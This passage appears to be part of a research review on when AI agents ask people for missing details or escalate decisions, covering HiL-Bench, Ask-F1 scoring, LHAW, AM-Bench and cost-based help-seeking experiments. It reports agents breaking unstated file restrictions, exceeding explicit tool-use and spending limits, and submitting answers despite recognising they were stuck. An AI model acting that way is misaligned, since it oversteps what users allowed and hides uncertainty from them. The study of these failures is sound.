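A better-informed model could have answered every question in Ackerman's game, but ordinary work also raises questions that only the person making the request can answer. Suppose the manager of a racing team asks for the number of "quick pit stops" last season. The answer depends on how short a stop must be for her to consider it quick.

When a request leaves out a necessary detail, as the one about Springfield does, a model can only guess what the user wants, and even the best model may have almost no chance of guessing right. Abstaining makes little sense in this case, because the user could supply the detail in one sentence.

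The hard part is noticing that something is missing. A model may be rightly confident that its code counts every stop under 25 seconds, but overlook that it made up the 25-second cutoff. It should also check the team's files before it asks, since the manager won't want to repeat a definition she has already written down.

### A test built from incomplete tasks

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* tests whether agents ask for missing details. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) developed it at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The benchmark has 300 tasks, half of them changes to real software projects and half questions that require a database query. Annotators removed or altered details so that every task had three to five gaps, 1,131 in all.

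About 42% of the gaps are missing details, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as quick. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for countries "in the Middle East", which people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions. For example, one task asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

The annotators avoided gaps that a sensible guess would fill. A missing retry count wouldn't qualify, because most programmers would choose three. The researchers also checked that models that couldn't ask passed each task no more than 5% of the time, and that at least one model came close to 90% when it got all the missing details at the start.

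Most gaps become apparent only once the agent starts working. To confirm this, the researchers let Claude Opus 4.6 read the descriptions of the database tasks and ask questions, but not look at the databases or their documentation. Its questions covered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could look at them.

To fill the pit-stop gap, an agent might find a table with the length of each stop, then search the documentation for a definition of "quick" and find none. It then calls a tool named ask_human with the question "What is the longest pit stop that counts as quick?" Behind the tool, a Llama model compares the question with a list of the task's gaps and returns the stored answer, say 25 seconds. The agent puts that number in its query and moves on to the next gap.

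If the agent had asked "Can you clarify the requirements?", it would have received only the fixed reply "irrelevant question". If it had chosen 30 seconds without asking, the query would have run normally and returned a plausible but wrong count. As with the monkeys' hints, asking isn't a way to refuse the task.

### Scoring the questions with Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

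Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In their example, an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five gaps and finds four of them. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, but its precision is only 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. A plain average of precision and recall would be 44%, so Ask-F1 penalizes an agent that asks about everything much more heavily.

Suppose an agent has asked n questions on a task with g gaps, and k of the questions each hit a different gap. Ask-F1 then simplifies to 2k/(n + g). One more question raises the expected score only if its chance of hitting a new gap is greater than half the current score. An agent with a score of 80% should therefore ask only if that chance is above 40%, and one with a score of 20% only if it is above 10%. Ask-F1 thus discourages questions that are unlikely to hit a new gap, but the threshold depends on the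 agent's score so far, not on how busy the person is.

### Results for models from early 2026

Each model had three attempts at every task and passed the task if any attempt succeeded. According to Scale Labs' web page on the test, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the prompt told agents that a knowledgeable person was available and that they should ask about anything they couldn't resolve themselves.

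| Model and tasks | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
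| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

These figures come from the paper's main results table, where the best pass rates with the tool are 39.3% for database tasks and 9.4% for programming. The paper's text gives them as 38% and 12%.

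The models clearly asked too little, but the pass rates exaggerate the problem because an agent must find every gap to pass. Claude found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four in a typical task on about 14% of attempts, and would succeed at least once in three attempts on about 36% of tasks. That is close to its actual pass rate. A user whose request lacks one detail would see a much smaller drop.

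Trinh and colleagues had another language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The two GPT models mostly carried on with a wrong assumption. Asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. The GPT models asked only one or two questions per task, at most about half the number of missing details. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but many were too broad, and only about a third asked about a missing detail.

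Claude often explored at length without taking the decisive step. The paper highlights that in 45% of one category of failures, Claude recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. This is weak evidence of bad judgment about asking, because the category contained only 20 runs, all from the version of the test without the tool for asking a person. With the tool, the share was 40%, or eight of 20 runs.

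HiL-Bench counts an agent as failing whether it declines an impossible task or guesses. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tests agents on vague instructions for managing computer systems, instead records requests for clarification, refusals, postponements and empty replies separately.

### Scores of newer models

Scores have risen quickly since then. In the paper's fuller list, GPT-5.5 passed 29% of all tasks, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.6. By October 2026, Scale Labs' leaderboard listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, MuseSpark 1.3 at 66.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. Scale doesn't say what these scores measure, but its earlier ranking used the pass rate with the tool. If this one does too, the best model now does about as well by asking as the early 2026 models did with full information (75% to 89%).

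Better questions are the most likely explanation, since the annotators chose gaps that are very hard to guess. But the leaderboard doesn't list recall or precision, so the best model may have asked many more questions than it needed. The scores also seem to cover all 300 tasks (79.67% is 239 of 300), and 200 of those tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them.

### Rewarding good questions

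Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for a question that identified a gap in the information and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or asked about a gap already resolved. At the end of the task, it received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

On a task with four gaps, a model that finds three of them with five questions scores 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45. A model that never asks scores 0. A model that finds all four with 50 questions scores 1.2 − 4.6 + 1 = −2.4, so asking about everything is worse than not asking at all.

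Finding a new gap on such a task is worth 0.55 points, including the final reward, and a useless question loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. Once an agent's Ask-F1 is above about 31%, a question needs a higher chance than that to improve the score, so this reward encourages somewhat more questions than the measure it is meant to improve.

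Unlike the rewards used to train models to search, this one is based on the questions the model asks and does not depend on whether the finished code works. Yet the trained model also passed more tasks. *HiL-Bench*, a blog post on the project (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks.

Trinh and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the two kinds of task. Each model also asked better questions on the kind it had not trained on, though the gains were smaller. The researchers conclude that the models learned to detect uncertainty they couldn't resolve, and didn't just pick up habits that suit one kind of task.

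The experiments were small, with 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks of each kind. One test task changes the pass rate by 3.3 points, and a model with a true pass rate of 20% could easily pass as few as three tasks or as many as nine. Ask-F1 is steadier because 30 tasks contain more than 100 gaps. An improvement of 28 points is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the smaller gains from transfer are less certain.

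The transfer could also have a simpler explanation. Both kinds of task have three to five gaps and use the same tool, which answers only narrow questions. A model that learned to ask roughly four narrow questions on every task could improve on both kinds without getting better at judging when it needs help.

### No task without a gap

All 300 HiL-Bench tasks are missing information the agent needs, because the researchers discarded any task that models could regularly pass without asking. The benchmark penalizes useless questions on these tasks, but it can't show whether an agent avoids asking questions when the instructions are complete. Ask-F1 couldn't measure this even if complete tasks were included, because recall on a task with no missing information is zero divided by zero.

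This matters most for the trained model. If half of a user's requests are complete and the model asks four questions about each of those, all of those questions are pointless interruptions. The researchers could test for this by giving the model the complete versions of their tasks, with the tool available, and counting its questions.

In *LHAW*, also from Scale AI, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing restraint. They removed details from tasks and had agents attempt them without being able to ask questions. In 70 of the 285 versions they kept, the agents reliably worked out what was missing and succeeded, so a question would only have wasted the user's time.

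Their results also include tool-use tasks with fewer gaps. GPT-5.2 could always pass these tasks with full instructions, but its pass rate fell to 44.7% when one detail was missing. Letting it ask a simulated user raised the rate to 68.4%. Asking recovered less than half of the loss, but the remaining shortfall was far smaller than those in HiL-Bench.

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) split the work between two agents, one that looks for missing information and one that writes the code. They tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, after removing details from the instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

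A blog post, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), gives further figures from a revised version of the study. An agent that couldn't ask solved 54.8%, and one with the full instructions solved 70.4%. The pair asked about 68.8% of the problems. The post's percentages imply these numbers:

| Problems | Total | Solved by the agent that couldn't ask | Solved by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
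| The pair asked | 344 | 153 | 227 |
| The pair did not ask | 156 | 121 | 120 |

So the pair did much better on the problems it asked about, and lost almost nothing by not asking about the others. This is good evidence of selective help-seeking, though the figures are secondhand. The pair may also have filled some gaps from memory. Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified because leading models have memorized many of its problems.

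The same arrangement was less selective with Kimi K2.6, an open model. It also solved 69.4% of problems, but it asked questions on 87% of them, and nearly three times as many on each. The two would tie in a ranking by problems solved, although the version with Kimi K2.6 takes up far more of the user's time.

*CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that Edwards and Schuster's approach often failed to ask necessary questions on another test. The paper also tested ClarifyGPT, which writes several programs for the same request and asks a question when they behave differently. ClarifyGPT asked many unnecessary questions, perhaps because programs can differ in ways that the user doesn't care about.

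### Gaps that do not stop the work

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared complete instructions with incomplete ones. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with something missing or ambiguous. They ran five models in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and instructions.

When the goal was unclear, the agents' task completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points. When a restriction was unclear or missing, such as a ban on opening certain files, they completed almost as many tasks, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 points. An agent that doesn't know a file is off limits can open it and finish the task without meeting an obstacle that would prompt a question.

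Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run that included a question and replaced its result with the same system's average result on the version of the task with no information missing. By this estimate, answers would have let the agents complete many of the tasks they left unfinished, but the agents would still have broken most of the restrictions they broke without answers. Users therefore can't rely on an agent to ask about a restriction that they forgot to mention.

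How often agents asked for information varied more between harnesses than between models. This counts against Trinh and colleagues' claim that poor help-seeking is a flaw in the models themselves. Differences between tests also count against it. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too much and Gemini models too little, whereas in HiL-Bench's database tasks, slightly later GPT models asked the least and Gemini models the most. The model versions differ, but how often a model asks in one test is evidently a poor predictor of how often it asks in another.

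### The simulated person

The ask_human tool makes results easy to repeat, but it is stricter than most people. It rejects broad questions and resolves at most one gap at a time, whereas a colleague might answer a vague question by listing several details or asking what the agent wants to know. Gemini's low precision may therefore be partly due to the tool's strictness.

The tool also rejects some valid questions. In a check against human judgments, it recognized 91% of them. At that rate, an agent that asked one valid question about each of four gaps would have about a 31% chance of having at least one rejected. The agent could rephrase a rejected question, but the rejection would still lower its precision.

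The Qwen model trained with the same tool, so part of its improvement may come from learning to phrase questions in ways the tool accepts. The team also chose the missing information, the measure and the reward, and works for a company that sells training data. Tests with real people, or on another group's tasks, would be stronger evidence that the model had learned to ask better questions.

The simulated person in HiL-Bench replies at once and always gives the right answer to a question it recognizes. Real people may take an hour to reply, give a wrong answer or not know what they want, so HiL-Bench doesn't test whether an agent can decide when a slow or unreliable helper is worth asking.

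## Whether models weigh the price and quality of help

Unlike HiL-Bench, two 2026 studies give the model the price of help, so researchers can compare its choices with the best ones available. In one, the helper is always right, so the model has only the price to weigh. The other also varies the helper's accuracy.

### Acting alone or passing the case to a person

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models decisions based on records of human behavior. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved an applicant, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model could act on it or escalate the case to a person.

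Escalating has a fixed labor cost, and acting on a wrong prediction has an error cost. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × error cost. By the same reasoning as in Chow's rule, the model should escalate when:

p < 1 − labor cost / error cost

If a wrong loan decision costs $40 and a loan officer's review costs $10, the confidence cutoff for acting without review is 1 − 10/40, or 75%. At 70% confidence, acting has an expected cost of $12, so the model should escalate. At 80%, the expected cost is $8, so it should act. A model that overestimates its chances of being right by 10 percentage points would start acting when its true chance is only 65%.

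Shaikh's formula for the last step of an answer gives the same cutoff if the stronger model is always right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju can assume a perfect helper because they count the human's decision as the right answer. That makes sense for a viewer's taste in films, but less for hotel cancellations, since a manager can't know whether a guest will cancel. Assuming a perfect helper also prevents the study from testing whether models respond to the quality of help.

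### Eight models, eight default thresholds

The researchers included an accuracy figure with each case, such as a simple statistical model's 91% accuracy on applicants with credit scores above 700. They varied this figure, fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates, and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%.

The last column below shows how many times worse than an escalation an error would have to be for that threshold to be right.

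| Model | Threshold | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% even for a prediction that is certain to be right. No error, however harmful, could justify that, though the result may partly reflect fitting a straight line to noisy data.

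The other thresholds are defaults rather than mistakes, because these prompts gave no costs. A company that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano without changing its instructions could have far more cases escalated to its staff. Model size doesn't predict the default. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalates much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

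DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also inferred the models' estimates of their own accuracy. They measured the escalation rate with the accuracy figure removed, then found the stated accuracy that had produced the same rate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 66% of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors canceled out. Its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. The method assumes that removing the figure changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy, which is doubtful if small changes in wording can shift a model's choices.

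### Stating the price, and time to reason about it

The researchers also gave two of the models a sentence stating that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which puts the cutoff at 75%. They tested this with and without extra reasoning. The table shows how often each model made the right choice for that cutoff.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No price, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
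| Price, little or no reasoning | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| No price, more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Price, more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

A model that hasn't seen the price has no way to derive the 75% cutoff, so its score mostly reflects how close its default cutoff is to 75%. The rows with a price are a fairer test. In those rows, more reasoning raised the share of right choices by 15 percentage points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini. Without the extra reasoning, Qwen made almost no use of the price.

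### A model that learned to calculate

Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on written calculations that multiplied the error rate, based on the accuracy given in the prompt, by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. At 82% accuracy, a ratio of 4 gives 0.18 × 4 = 0.72, so the model should act, while a ratio of 8 gives 1.44, so it should escalate.

The tests combined four sets of cases with three ways of wording the costs. The trained model scored 100% on eleven of the twelve combinations and 98.3% on the other. The film cases were new to it, so it had learned a general procedure.

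When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model's score fell to about 84% on the two sets they tested. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually choosing one between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates how well the trained model could estimate its own chances of success. The test used cost ratios of 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50, which put the cutoffs for acting at 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 90%, 95% and 98%. A model that always assumed 80% accuracy would act at the first two ratios and escalate at the rest. If its true accuracy were 65%, it would make the wrong choice only at a ratio of 4, and would score 83% without any ability to estimate its own accuracy. At a ratio of 4, the trained model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

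The model therefore learned to calculate from a number in the prompt without learning to judge itself. This skill is still useful if someone can supply an accurate number. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), which studies agents that are penalized for exploring, likewise reports that calibrated probabilities are key to good decisions.

### An expert with a stated accuracy

You and colleagues varied both the price and the quality of an expert's help. They gave seven open models 2,291 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions on many subjects. The models replied with a digit from 1 to 4 to answer, or 5 to consult the expert.

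Each model saw each question under 54 sets of terms. The expert was 60%, 80% or 95% accurate. The fixed fee was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 points, and the waiting penalty was 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.45, 0.8 or 1.5. A right answer earned 1 point from either source and a wrong one earned 0, so a model should ask when:

confidence < expert accuracy − fee − waiting penalty

Under some of these terms, a model should never ask. If the expert is 60% accurate, the fee is 0.2 and the waiting penalty is 0.2, the model should ask only when its best guess has less than a 20% probability of being right, but the best guess among four options always has at least a 25% probability.

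The researchers measured the model's confidence with a separate prompt that didn't mention the expert. They could then hold confidence fixed and test whether the model's choices changed with the price and quality of the expert's help, as the rule requires.

| Measure | Under the rule | The seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Change in asking when the waiting penalty rises from 0 to 0.1 | −10.1 to −15.6 points | −0.6 to +14.4 points |
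| Change in asking when the expert's accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, with free help | +42.0 to +72.4 points | −4.3 to +5.6 points |
| Share of trials with a request at a waiting penalty of 0.8 | 0% | 20.3% to 96.2% |
| Share of trials with a request at a waiting penalty of 1.5 | 0% | 20.8% to 94.1% |

The models asked for help less often when they were more confident. Doubling the odds that an answer was right lowered the odds of asking by 30% to 61%, depending on the model. But the models gave little weight to the quality or price of the help.

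### Asking at a certain loss

Poor calibration can't explain the result at the highest waiting penalty, because at that penalty even a right answer from the expert scores less than a wrong one from the model.

At that penalty, a request for help scores −0.82 points on average across the nine combinations of fee and expert accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time would score 60 points per 100 questions if it never asked, but about −73 if it asked on 94 of them at random.

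A small penalty for waiting often made models ask for help more. When the penalty rose from 0 to 0.1, the share of trials on which they asked rose by 12 to 14 percentage points for four of the seven models. Qwen3-32B then asked on 83.9% of the questions in its most confident tenth, although no model had asked on more than 52% of that group when there was no penalty. Under the rule, no model should have asked on more than 4.9%.

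One possible reason is that any extra text about the expert makes a model more likely to ask. You and colleagues tested something close to this by adding a statement that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points deducted. Five models asked more, by up to 23 percentage points, although the statement gave them no reason to. Three models then asked less when the wait was lengthened to 10 seconds, by 8.1 percentage points in one and less than 2 in the others.

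They also ran the same question with and without a price, and copied some of the model's activations from each run into the other. In two of the three models they examined, this reproduced the price's effect on the model's preference for asking. So the price does influence the decision inside the model, but often in the wrong direction.

A reminder to maximize the expected score didn't solve the problem. With the reminder, the share of questions on which Gemma asked for help still rose by 12 percentage points when the first charge was introduced, then fell by 9.8 points when the charge rose to 1.5. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure with abstention. Models kept answering as the penalty for errors rose, and telling them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty made almost no difference.

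### A better expert, hardly more requests

The models' weak response to expert accuracy is an equally serious problem. When help is free, a model that is 70% confident in its answer should ask an expert who is 95% accurate and ignore one who is 60% accurate. Four of the seven models instead asked slightly less often when the expert was more accurate.

Models in other tests have made more use of information about a helper. In Ackerman's game, nearly all models delegated more to a better teammate, but they saw the teammate's results on 50 questions instead of a single percentage, and many of the models were much larger.

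Models also differ widely in how much they weigh the reliability of advice they have already received. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong suggestion and described its source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. As the stated reliability went from 20% to 90%, a Gemma model's score on the paper's measure of following the suggestion rose from 1.3% to 58.6%. The score for Qwen3-32B, which is also in You and colleagues' study, stayed between 26% and 28%.

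A model can respond to a source's stated accuracy without using it properly. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a Gemma and a Qwen model moved toward a predictor's choice among four options even when the prompt said the predictor was right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance, or 0% of the time. At 0%, the models should have moved away from the predictor's choice, since it was always wrong.

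### Correct arithmetic in the wrong place

You et al. also tested whether the models could identify and compare the numbers involved. In a task with no exam questions, six of the seven models always identified the expert's accuracy correctly, and all seven picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But when they had to combine their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the price, they chose the better action 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. Always asking or always answering would have scored 50%.

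When the prompt gave the expected score of each action, the models chose correctly 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. So they mostly had trouble working out the two scores, not choosing between them.

As a possible remedy, the researchers put both scores in the prompt while three models answered real questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. This lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points in the first version of the test, and no model had a statistically reliable gain in total score. Unrelated text of the same length did much less harm, so something about the scores interfered with answering.

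*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found a similar gap between prompts that contained only numbers and prompts that also included a question. Small open models were told the probability that an answer was correct and the threshold above which they should give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.18 with the numbers alone and 0.04 when the prompt also included a question and the model's own answer.

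### How far the results extend

The paper by You and colleagues is a preprint, and its main models are small, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers also turned off reasoning and read each decision from the first token of the reply, so the models could not write out a calculation first. Writing out a calculation helped most in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study. A model that reasons before it chooses might avoid many of these mistakes.

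The choice of models also matters, because the main experiment included only models that asked for help on between 5% and 95% of questions when the expert was free and 80% accurate. This excluded models that almost never ask, which would rarely have asked when doing so was certain to leave them worse off.

A side experiment covered 46 models, including commercial ones such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. At the highest waiting penalty, 28 of them clearly asked for help on more than 5% of questions, and 16 on more than half, so the problem is common but not universal. The comparison between models is rough because some answered only 100 questions at each penalty level and reply formats varied.

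### Training on the payoff

You and colleagues then trained three of the small models to choose better. Their main method, confidence-anchored payoff training, raises this quantity:

q × A + (1 − q) × z

Here q is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the model's preference for asking, A is the expected score from consulting the expert, and z is the model's confidence before training. If z is 0.5 and A is 0.7, raising q increases the total, so training makes the model more likely to ask, whereas an A of 0.3 would make it less likely to ask. Keeping z fixed prevents the model from raising its expected score just by becoming more confident. Other terms in the formula discourage changes to the model's answers.

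The researchers compared this with two other methods. One trained the model to imitate the better action, and the other set a target probability of asking that rose smoothly with the gap between A and z. With all three methods, regret on new questions fell by 59% to 87%, from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041.

Much of that improvement doesn't require reading the terms. In a control run with Qwen3-4B, the researchers gave each question another question's terms, so the terms no longer indicated the right choice. Regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% for the main method. The control model had probably learned to answer most questions itself, which is a good default when asking for help often loses more points than it gains. Its regret also fell at waiting penalties higher than any in training, but rose when the penalty was for answering alone.

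The properly trained models learned something about the accuracy and price of help, since their regret also fell on combinations of the two that they hadn't seen in training. But SmolLM3-3B did worse than before training when the waiting penalty went above its training range.

### Equal offers, different choices

Regret can fall even while a model becomes less consistent. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer and gets these offers on the same question:

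| Expert accuracy | Total price | Expected score from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Answering alone is worth 0.70, so the model should turn down all three. If it accepts only the last, it is responding to the expert's high accuracy without fully subtracting the price.

You et al. put together groups of three equal offers and counted how often a model's choices within a group differed. They differed in 5% to 10% of groups before training and in 11% to 31% after.

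The untrained models were consistent largely because they ignored the terms. A model that asks for help on every question would be perfectly consistent. In its control run with swapped terms, for example, Qwen3-4B made inconsistent choices in fewer than 1% of groups. Training made the models respond to accuracy and price, but their choices did not depend only on the difference between the two.

The inconsistent choices also lose only about 0.1 points each when wrong, because the researchers set the equal offers about that far above or below the model's confidence. Regret could fall so much because training removed many of the larger errors elsewhere. Inconsistency still matters for anyone who sets the price, because presenting the same offer in another form could change how often the model asks.

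DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's trained model got perfect scores, but its task was easier. The model was given its accuracy in the prompt and wrote out the calculation, whereas the models in the study by You and colleagues had to rely on their own confidence and reply with a single digit.

Moon trained an OLMo model to follow a stated threshold for abstaining, but the training proved fragile. After training at thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75%, it answered about 1% of questions. With the added line "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered over 93%. Another version, trained at four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the added line still made it answer nearly all of them.

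### Letting an outside rule decide

Since the models struggled to apply the rule, You and colleagues also had an outside program apply it for them. Eight small models could answer trivia questions themselves or call a tool that returned an answer from Qwen3-32B, which had been right on 64% of a separate set of questions. The program compared each model's calibrated confidence with 0.64 minus the price.

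The outside rule and the model chose from the same stored answers, so any difference in score came from their choices. The outside rule scored 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the model's own choices did.

A simpler rule that ignored confidence on individual questions did just as well. It used only the model's average accuracy on the separate set, so it sent either every question to the expert or none, depending on the price. It earned 0.185 to 0.276 points more than the models' own choices. The gain therefore came from responding to the price, not from picking out the questions where help was most useful.

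Confidence had little chance to help in this test. In some of the 18 conditions, the penalty applied to answering alone rather than to asking. In seven of the 18, the penalty was so extreme that the rule would make the same choice on every question. The confidence ratings were also poor, and Gemma's calibrated confidence was 0.516 on every question. The rule also assumed that the expert was 64% accurate on every question, so it had the usual weakness of a cutoff based on confidence alone.

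An outside rule also needs to be calibrated on questions like the ones it will be used on. You et al. could do this because both of their question sets came from TriviaQA. Moon used TriviaQA to calibrate a similar rule for abstaining, then applied it to PopQA, whose questions are often more obscure. At a threshold of 75%, the rule scored below a model that always abstains.

### When nobody states how good the help is

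Outside an experiment, a model isn't told how accurate a search tool will be on each question. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared how seven models performed with and without a tool, then let them choose whether to use it. In one task, the models described people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs, with web search as the tool. These are the factual accuracy scores for four of the models, with the share of questions on which they searched in brackets.

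| Model | Never search | Always search | Model chooses | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

None of the seven models scored higher when choosing whether to search than when always searching, but searching less could still be reasonable. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.04 points lower per question but avoided 70 of every 100 searches, which is a good trade if avoiding a search is worth more than about 0.06 points. Skipping most searches also made sense for GPT-5.5, which gained almost nothing from searching every time.

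The scores in the hindsight column are probably higher than a better chooser could achieve, because the column takes the better of two scores for each question and some of the difference between them is luck. Luck is especially a factor for GPT-5.5, whose answers vary from run to run.

Search can also do harm. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B described 150 of the 500 subjects well, and searching made 48 of those descriptions worse. It described the other 350 poorly or only moderately well, and searching improved 154 of those.

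Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' activations to predict when a model would do badly without help. For most models, the classifiers were more accurate than asking the model whether it needed help. Similar classifiers that predicted whether the tool would improve the answer were much less reliable. Activations can't show what a search will return, even though they may show what the model knows. This supports the earlier point that the benefit of help is harder to estimate than the model's own chance of being right.

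Wu and colleagues also found that information about costs sometimes made the models' choices worse, and that the models often exceeded explicit limits on tool use. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that agents frequently broke hard spending limits, and that feedback about costs in the prompt wasn't enough to prevent this. A program can enforce a limit by blocking further calls, but the agent may still have spent its budget on the wrong questions.

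### Some of the requests may be refusals

In You and colleagues' task, models could avoid answering only by asking for help, so some of the requests may have been refusals, though the experiment didn't test for this. Kumaran and colleagues' abstention test had almost the same layout, but its fifth option was to abstain rather than ask for help. A model that treats the fifth option as a way to avoid answering in both tasks would choose it when its confidence is low, and would give little weight to the expert's accuracy or the price of help. The models You and colleagues tested behaved much like this.

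Refusal doesn't explain everything the models did, because a model that was only avoiding answers wouldn't be expected to ask more often when a small charge is added. The result also doesn't depend entirely on the fifth digit. In the trivia experiment, where models asked by calling a tool, five of the eight still asked on more than 5% of questions when asking guaranteed a loss, and Gemma asked on 90.3%.

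The wording of a prompt could affect abstention as much as any tendency to avoid answering. When Moon told models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", average abstention rose from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The models in You and colleagues' task may similarly have responded more to the presence of a fifth option than to its terms. A separate option to abstain for 0 points would help show which requests for help were refusals, because abstaining would always score better than asking at the highest waiting penalty.

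## Measuring help requests apart from refusals

A model that can abstain may still keep asking for help, either because asking is its default way of not answering or because it wrongly predicts that help will always work. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to know how help would have affected the answer to each question and check whether the model's requests change when the help changes.

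### Sorting the questions

The experimenter begins with two sets of forced trials. In the first, the model answers every question alone, with no mention of help. In the second, it answers the same questions in new conversations and must take help from the helper it will later be free to use. Lin and colleagues similarly advise that when an agent's own confidence decides when it stops, the evaluator should switch that control off or correct for it, because otherwise the agent influences which cases are counted.

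Each question falls into one of four classes, depending on the two results. The scores below use the earlier +1, −1, 0 scheme, with a penalty of 0.2 for help.

| Alone | With help | Class | Best action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Solved alone | Answer | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Solved only with help | Ask | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Solved neither way | Abstain | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Spoiled by help | Answer | 1 |

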